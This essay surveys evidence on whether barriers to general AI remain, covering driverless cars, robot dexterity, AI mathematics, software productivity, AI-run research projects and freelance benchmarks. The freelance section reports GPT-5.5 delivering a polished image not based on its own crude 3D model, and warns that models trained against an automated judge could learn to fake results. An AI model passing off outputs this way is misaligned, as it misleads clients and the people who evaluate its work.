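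An uneven profile is not in itself evidence for the barrier view. People would look just as uneven on a test built around what machines do best, such as recalling facts from thousands of books. A weakness is a barrier only if it matters for most of what people do and persists while other abilities improve. On-the-spot reasoning doesn't meet the second condition. Its score rose from 0 to 7 in two years, even though the tests require solving new problems and working out what other people think. Vision and hearing also improved.

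Storing memories is the best candidate. Its score stayed at zero while the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, because the numbers inside a language model normally stop changing when training ends, so nothing that happens in a conversation alters them. More training of the same kind gives the model more knowledge at the start but doesn't enable it to learn while in use. Speed and retrieval, which includes not making things up, didn't improve between the two models either.

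Developers can work around the problem by giving a model notes, or by putting a long record of its earlier work back into the prompt. Reynolds considers this a way of faking memory. It can still be very effective, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning. But an ARC-AGI-3 game is far shorter than a job, and an employee with ten years' experience has learned much that nobody wrote down.

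## Driverless cars and household robots

Driving and housework require vision and movement, which METR's tasks leave out. Most adults can do both jobs while thinking about something else, so if the easy–hard argument is right, machines should have struggled with them. Companies nonetheless promised driverless cars by 2020, and Mitchell begins her paper with those promises.

In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. A year later *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None of this happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built the robots that Dreyfus discussed, keeps a list of twenty such forecasts made by company executives around 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard,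 2026 January 01* that eighteen of them had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true by then. His standard is strict, though. He doesn't count a car as driverless if it can request help from a person elsewhere.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. By July 2026 anyone with an app could hail one in more than ten US cities, and Waymo was preparing to open in four more, with plans for London, Munich and Singapore. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, nearly 50 million of them from April through June.

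Its rivals are far behind. General Motors' Cruise stopped its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed a year later. Amazon's Zoox covers small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin started with an employee in the front passenger seat. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's taxis all still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

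Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault. These are its figures up to March 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all five areas | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
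| Serious injury or death, all five areas | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because a federal agency estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.

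The gap would remain without the adjustments, though its size would change. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate falls from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo's is still 73% lower. The San Francisco figure depends heavily on the weighting by district, but even if human drivers there crashed only as often as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would be 71% lower. The figures for serious injuries are less certain because Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

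Waymo could not match its cars and human drivers by time of day, which matters because late-night driving is riskier. The human drivers also include drunk and distracted people, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the counts.

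These results count against the claim that machines can't do what people find easy. Spotting a cyclist at dusk and braking in time is close to the kind of skill Moravec had in mind, and Waymo reports 84% fewer crashes that injure cyclists. The cars still make mistakes or meet situations where braking isn't enough. One struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica after slowing, by Waymo's account, from about 17 to 6 miles an hour. The Verge Today reports that the child had minor injuries and that federal investigators were looking into the crash.

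### How the cars handle rare events

Waymo says 270 million miles is equivalent to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so one lifetime is at most 900,000 miles. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a situation that a person meets once in a lifetime comes up in the fleet about four times a week, and the cars need some way to deal with it.

Waymo's driverless cars rely partly on preparation. They carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and they stay within areas that Waymo has mapped in detail. They also avoid some conditions. None of the five areas in Waymo's safety figures gets much snow, and Brooks reports that the company pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

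People also help the cars, and Brooks distinguishes three groups. Customer support staff take calls from passengers. Remote staff can look through a car's cameras and advise it, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, but they don't steer it. Gig workers travel to the cars to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. Brooks repeats a belief that cars request advice every few miles, but he gives no source, and the companies don't publish the rate.

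A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much driverless cars can depend on human help. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company suspended service.

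Remote help needs few staff when requests are rare and unrelated, but a blackout, an earthquake or a big public event can leave many cars needing help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, for 30 seconds each time. Eight or nine people can handle the average load. If a blackout raises the rate to twenty requests per car per hour, the company needs about 167 people. According to Brooks, Waymos again caused traffic jams for hours on 4 July 2026 as crowds gathered for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

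Brooks also describes an encounter on the steep, narrow street outside his house. A FedEx driver was loading a pallet, and part of the nine-foot load stuck out beyond the side of the truck. A Waymo with no passengers came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed up, but it tried twice more before it turned round and left. He infers that a remote worker had told it to leave. He thinks any human driver would have understood that the truck would leave uphill and would have found another way.

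We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, and human drivers do foolish things on narrow streets too. But the car's main problem was probably working out what the FedEx driver was doing, why someone was walking at it, and what would happen next, rather than seeing or steering. The common-sense argument is about this kind of difficulty. In driving, machines have made more progress on perception and movement, the hard side of Moravec's paradox, than on understanding odd situations.

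### Slow invention and slow deployment

Narayanan uses driverless cars as an example of slow deployment. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, he notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and argues that there was little reason to doubt the technology would eventually work. He thinks governments had plenty of time to prepare and wasted it.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2012 he rode in a Google car that took him onto a highway and safely back. He still considers Waymo's current service tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the whole country.

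But the invention still needed work after 2012 before it could spread. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one injury crash every 256,000 miles. A car that crashed a hundred times as often would still complete a 30-mile demonstration without an injury about 99% of the time, so a successful ride is almost no evidence that the car is safe enough to send out alone. Much of the work between the demonstration and the taxi service went into reaching that level of safety, which is the kind of difficulty Bar-Hillel warned about with his 80% fallacy.

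The forecasts for 2020 seem to have failed mainly at this stage. By contrast, expanding from a few cities to fifty mostly takes money, vehicles, permits and local support staff. Some of the delay is technical, because new cities still require preparation and testing. If Waymo could open in a new city without mapping it or testing there first, that would suggest a more general driving ability.

Forecasts of general AI can also go wrong by overlooking rare failures behind an impressive demonstration, or by ignoring the years a reliable system may take to change the economy. Software is much cheaper to copy than cars, though Brooks thinks even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely. Such slow adoption would delay the effects of general AI, but it would not show that the invention was far off.

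### How robots learn chores

Videos of humanoid robots give a confusing picture of what is hard for machines. Fortune (2025) reports that robots that can do a backflip often struggle with stairs or a glass of water. Brooks attributes the difference to preparation. Engineers use reinforcement learning to perfect a routine for a particular floor and set of walls, whereas a child can walk through an unfamiliar house with towels on the floor. If he is right, a backflip is like chess in that the conditions are fixed in advance. The roboticist Posa wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (October 2025) that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity.

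Many companies now train robots with vision-language-action models, which resemble language models but output movements. Engineers start with a model trained on text and images from the web. It has already learned what a knife and a jar of peanut butter look like, and that the peanut butter goes on the bread. Human operators then steer robots through many tasks by remote control to create recordings of the camera images, the instructions and the arm movements. Engineers train the model on these recordings to produce movements like the operators' from the images and instructions. For a particular chore, they usually add further demonstrations. When the robot works on its own, the model takes in the current images, outputs a short series of movements, and repeats this until the job is done.

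The web-trained model can't do this alone. The robotics company Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) therefore treats the paradox as a shortage of data. This explanation differs from Moravec's evolutionary account but is compatible with it, and it is more hopeful because companies can collect data if that is what's missing.

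Physical Intelligence tested its approach on chores that someone else had chosen. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson had published fifteen tasks for humanoid robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company completed eleven within months.

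| Event | Gold-medal task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door | Done |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up | Not possible, because the gripper doesn't fit in the sleeve; the robot turned a sock inside out for silver |
| Tools | Use a key | Done |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Done only with a tool, against the rules; the robot used a dog-waste bag for silver |
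| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Done |

A task counts as "done" if the robot could do it, even unreliably. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete five chores in a row only about 4% of the time (0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04). The company said it hadn't done everything it could to raise the success rate.

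For comparison, Physical Intelligence gave the same demonstrations to a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robots. That model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way on average. So practice on other chores helped the robot learn new ones from little data (under nine hours for most tasks), which is some evidence against a strict first-step argument about manual skill.

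However, the robot had demonstrations for each of these tasks, and Physical Intelligence reports no success rate for unfamiliar homes or for chores without demonstrations. A household robot would need to handle both. Brooks has founded several robot companies, including one that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could get around a cluttered home with steps. He thinks the "homes" in most videos are film sets, with wide, clear paths and no people.

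Brooks wrote in January 2026 that all live demonstrations of humanoids handling objects used a hidden or remote operator, and that companies also planned to rely on one in customers' homes. A remotely operated robot may still do useful work, but the skill involved is the operator's. Physical Intelligence's 52% figure is more informative because the company's trained model controlled the robot's movements.

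### Whether dexterity needs touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Tesla and Figure were training robots on the wrong data. The companies mainly used videos of people's hands, which show how the fingers move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

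He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, couldn't pick one up from the table, and took about four times as long. She could still see and could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

Brooks accepts that machines learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data. But he points out that engineers already knew how to record and transmit sound, pictures and text in a form that kept what people need, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most systems learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concluded that the first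 profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Holson, who works closely with Brooks, meant his tasks to illustrate the problem. He chose several because he thought they would require a sense of force or many-fingered hands. After seeing the results, he wrote that he had been wrong. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying that the company solved them "with pure vision and pincer grippers". This is a strong reply to the claim that such chores are impossible without touch, because Holson had named the obstacle in advance and the robots overcame it in about three months.

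It is a weaker reply to Brooks's forecast, because he was writing about profitable robots, and one that fails half the time isn't likely to be profitable. The match experiment also fits the results quite well, since the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, though slowly and after several failures. Touch may be unnecessary for doing a chore once but important for doing it quickly and reliably. Alternatively, more practice may make up for the lack of touch.

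Physical Intelligence has also published work on how robots become able to learn from videos of people as the models get larger, which bears directly on Brooks's complaint about video. Two of its researchers argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that intelligence rather than hardware has held robots back. The dress shirt is a small counterexample, because Physical Intelligence says the gripper didn't fit.

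Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training two copies of the same robot, one with touch sensors in its fingers and one without, on the same growing set of demonstrations. If only the robot without touch stopped improving well below human reliability, Brooks would be right that touch is what is missing. If both kept improving at about the same rate, touch would not be the main obstacle. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, because Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Physical Intelligence sells the learning approach.

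### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has made his views easier to prove wrong than most sceptics have. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars and robots with dates attached, and he reviews them every year.

| Prediction from 2018 | Earliest date he gave | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |
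| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | More than ten cities |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | None, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Good progress with suction grippers, very slow progress with fingers |

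Most of these predictions have held up, and he now thinks several of his dates are too early. But predictions that something won't happen before a given date are easy to get right, so the scorecard is better evidence against the optimists' dates than for his own estimates of when robots will arrive.

The first row is the clearest problem for Brooks. He expected this taxi service in 2032 at the earliest, but from a passenger's point of view it arrived about eight years sooner. Brooks doesn't count it fully, because people intervene and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. The cars promised in 2018 were indeed supposed to need no such help. Still, someone who had relied on his date would have been surprised to find driverless cars carrying paying passengers all over San Francisco in 2024.

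The two sides' predictions about humanoid robots will be easier to compare. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang as saying in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away, not five. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If humanoids reliably do ordinary housework without remote operators by 2030, Brooks will have been badly wrong. If they are still mostly giving demonstrations then, Huang will have been too optimistic, as the car executives were.

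### Physical skill and general AI

If general AI has to do physical work, the lack of a household robot is a serious gap. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that the gap is narrowing but don't show that it is nearly closed. A robot's trouble with shirt sleeves is irrelevant if general AI is defined purely by cognitive ability.

Driverless cars are harder to set aside than household robots, because some of their remaining problems are cognitive. Working out that a truck is about to leave uphill takes understanding rather than dexterity. But Waymo built its system for driving, so its trouble with the truck doesn't show that a leading language model would misread the same scene. A good safety record doesn't show that general AI is near either, since Waymo, like the builders of Deep Blue, spent years on a single task.

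Robots that learn many chores with one model could eventually be better evidence. If the amount of new data they need for each additional chore keeps falling, until a robot can do an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home after someone explains it, the easy–hard argument will lose its best remaining example. If every new chore still needs hours of demonstrations, robots may become very useful in particular jobs without coming much closer to the housekeeper Mitchell mentioned.

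## Machines at work in mathematics, software and research

Household robots struggle partly because every chore involves handling things, whereas mathematics, software and AI research can be done almost entirely on a computer. Language models have made some of their fastest progress in these fields, and their results there are the strongest evidence for the view that the arguments against expecting general AI soon have been overturned. But much of this progress has come on tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. It is less clear that the success has carried over to work such as choosing which mathematical problems to study or finding out what a software customer needs.

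### From test problems to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, most of them unpublished. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can score the models' answers.

| Model | When | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch | July 2025 | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Late 2025 | 13% |
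| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, so Astra's score comes from a slightly different test than the earlier scores. Errors in the original 48 problems may have lowered those earlier scores, but they can't explain most of the rise.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see some of its problems, so its models may have trained on them. That wouldn't explain the Tier 4 scores of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, because both did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems, and Epoch kept the other 20 private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems in two runs,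 five of them from the private group.

The models of 2025 seemed to have a ceiling on FrontierMath. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, and the share of problems it solved at least once levelled off below 50%. Counting every run of every available model raised the share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that endless repetition would not take it past 70%. That guess may well have been right about those models, but neither it nor the low score at the benchmark's launch was a guide to what models would do a year later.

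Open problems are a better test than a benchmark, because they usually have no published answer for a model to have memorised. In early 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof, with mixed results. Scientific American quotes one of the mathematicians as saying the correct solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". OpenAI's attempt included feedback from human experts, although the rules barred mathematical help from people.

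In May an OpenAI model settled a question that Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 (Shein, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). Given n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the number stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this limit, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that the conjecture fails for δ = 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a companion paper, and one of them, Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

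Such results have become very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that an early version of Astra found to ten more open problems, and reports that finding them cost about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims cover some famous problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming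 Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems attempted.

Outside mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has claimed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error in one argument affected all three, and revised 14 others. On 17 October the papers were still awaiting independent scrutiny. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI estimated the computing but did not name the model or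 publish the prompts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much guidance the model had.

Even if only one family in ten holds up, a single model will have solved dozens of open problems. That would be a remarkable step beyond competition questions and hard to dismiss as a shortcut. But people chose and stated the problems, and nobody has tested whether a model can pick a fruitful question or build a theory that mathematicians want to use.

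### Proofs that a computer can check

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection also have a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A Lean proof states each step precisely enough for a program to check that it follows from the earlier ones. The program would normally reject a proof with a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers.

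Automatic checking also greatly reduces the human work needed for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of theorem once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts it produces about 100 correct proofs, which a program can find quickly. After training on those proofs, the model succeeds more often in the next round. A mathematician who took an hour to check each attempt would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. After training, the checker can also discard wrong proofs before anyone reads them.

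A proof checker such as Lean can verify only what someone has written down. Suppose a programmer states in Lean that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove (4 = 1 + 3, for example), and Lean will accept the proof although the real problem is still open. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or interesting. A company that wanted to train a model to choose good research questions would need another source of feedback, and experts might take years to find out which questions were good.

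### A company that tried to double its output

Programs can be tested automatically too, but a program that passes its tests may still be the wrong thing to build. Companies also have to fit new code into what they already have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. Productivity meant the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is accepted.

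The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those colleagues go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, rather than 1.5.

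A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working on more days, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues consider this strong evidence that AI raised output. They are less sure how much it did, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. Their stricter estimate, which allows for changes in each calendar month, is that output rose by a factor of 1.5 at the developers' actual level of use.

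The gain was large in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 and barely present in the company's older ones, which date back as far as 2012. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would make it hard for a model to change the code safely, though He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews overtook human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company later had to undo about the same share of changes as before. That is reassuring about the average change, but a company that makes twice as many changes at the same failure rate has twice as many failures.

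Public projects show a similar weakening of human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 AI organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators". Only about 50% of the fleet operators' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such AI tools were common, so AI can't fully explain the difference.

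### More code, fewer extra products

A rise in code doesn't have to produce an equal rise in finished software. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor attribute such gaps to slow deployment, as Narayanan did with driverless cars. People still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it, and organisations are slow to change how they do this. A made-up example shows that this could account for the whole gap. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 are coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce only 30% more releases, even if the model's code is perfect.

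The obvious reply is that AI may take over the other 64 hours too. It had already begun to at the company He and colleagues studied, where automated review spread within months without a rise in the failure rate. This reply is good for reviewing for faults but weaker for deciding what to build, because test runs don't show whether customers will want the result. The flat downloads are consistent with this, although new software also takes time to attract users.

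### AI doing AI research

AI companies report that their models already help build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Neither company's claim has had much outside checking.

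Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Narayanan, tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* whether an agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, could do a whole research project by itself. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data, as might happen when a hospital starts to treat much older patients. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, a budget for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

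Both graders rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early ones. But the agents tried those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up too soon. On the first question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. On the second, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the 110 hours it had left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap".

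The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The same collaborators gave the papers a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Even people who study these systems closely therefore underestimated the agents' engineering, and may have slightly overestimated the quality of their research.

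The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers many times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the failure very well. In about fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better study. They also spent less than half of their money for running costs. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, but the research had much the same faults.

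Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the researchers, as they disclose, are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The researchers published their reviews and many of their records so that others could check their judgment. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model of the time because the company had limited the model's ability to do AI research.

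The result is compatible with Anthropic's figure because a company's research includes a lot of engineering and many tasks with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster. A model could lead much of that work and still fail at an open question. If that kind of work is enough to speed up AI progress, a lack of research judgment may delay general AI less than the two rejections suggest.

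### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on computer work outside mathematics and AI research. It uses 240 finished projects bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and earned them a median of $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

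| System | Share of projects completed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists nothing newer than Fable 5. The rise took less than eight months and came partly from better test conditions. The newer models had professional software, up to 24 hours per project and larger budgets. A second model also criticised their drafts, which helped. Criticism can apparently help more with a file that won't open or a video that is too short than with a research design that is weak overall.

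The first agents often made mistakes that any freelancer would have noticed, such as delivering an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Some later failures are harder to spot. In one case, a client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. An automated judge could easily miss this. The Center for AI Safety's own AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while people had put it at 6.3%. A model trained to satisfy such a judge might get better at faking pictures rather than at designing bathrooms.

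Fable 5's score of 15.8% doesn't mean it has 15.8% of a freelancer's ability. Nobody has reported how often a second freelancer would match the first one's work, so a good human score might be well below 100%. But the index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which are probably harder for a model. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in this and two similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

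How well models do may depend a lot on how detailed their instructions are. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks, models were already close to human experts in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval describes each task in detail, while freelance briefs leave much unsaid. Working out what a client means without being told is close to what Mitchell calls common sense. A freelancer can also ask the client, which the test doesn't allow.

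The index gives little support to the general easy–hard argument. Models did not succeed less often at jobs that take people longer, so time horizons are a poor summary of these results. But models didn't clearly succeed more often at those jobs either. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, and failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game.

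Effects on the freelance market have so far been modest. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang studied 2.26 million contracts on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, and a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while profiles, education and ratings became worse ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies have an interest in that message, but some kinds of work can easily shrink while others grow.

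### Missing judgment or missing feedback

One explanation for these uneven results is that models lack common sense and judgment. They can solve a problem once someone has stated it, but they are bad at noticing that a plan is failing or that a result is not what anyone wanted. The other explanation is that models do badly where they have had little feedback in training and have little context for the work, and that organisations need time to adapt. The barrier view depends on something like the first explanation. The second fits the overturned view better, because companies can give models more feedback and context.

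The feedback explanation accounts well for the results in mathematics, the weak results in old code and the gap between code and releases. It also fits the rapid, sixfold rise in the success rate on freelance projects, which a fixed lack of judgment should have prevented. But easy checking can't fully explain performance, because the best models still pass only about 41% to 46% of the professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, even though a program can verify the outcomes.

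The rejected research papers support the judgment explanation, because the agents had criticism, money and time, and no organisation had to adapt to them. A defender of the feedback explanation can answer that companies have trained models on few complete research projects, so the agents had never learned how to respond to such criticism. Kirgis and colleagues say that a reliable automatic judge of research could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They couldn't tell whether their own AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

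The two explanations suggest different things for the period up to late 2028.

| | If judgment is missing | If feedback, context and time are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open research questions | Expert authors still reject most agent papers, for the same reasons as in 2026 | Rejections become much rarer once companies can grade whole projects |
| Freelance projects | Scores level off at projects where the brief leaves a lot unsaid | Scores keep rising, and rise further when agents can ask the client |
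| Software companies | Releases continue to lag far behind code, even after years of practice | Releases catch up as companies reorganise, even without better models |
| Old code | Gains stay small when the model gets full documentation | Gains grow when the model gets full documentation |

The last two rows are the most useful because researchers could test them with today's models. A higher freelance score would be harder to interpret. Companies can train a model on thousands of similar projects, and it might learn what clients usually want without getting better at unusual requests. Companies can also train on research papers, so the questions would have to come from fields they hadn't used for training.

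## Whether performance proves general intelligence, and the bets that test it

People with poor judgment can still be generally intelligent, so language models might be generally intelligent even if they lack judgment. Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment of 2 February 2026 that current models already are, because general intelligence best explains what they can do. Several critics replied that good performance can't show that a model is generally intelligent. A few sceptics have bet money on what AI will be able to do by a certain date.

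### The argument from behaviour

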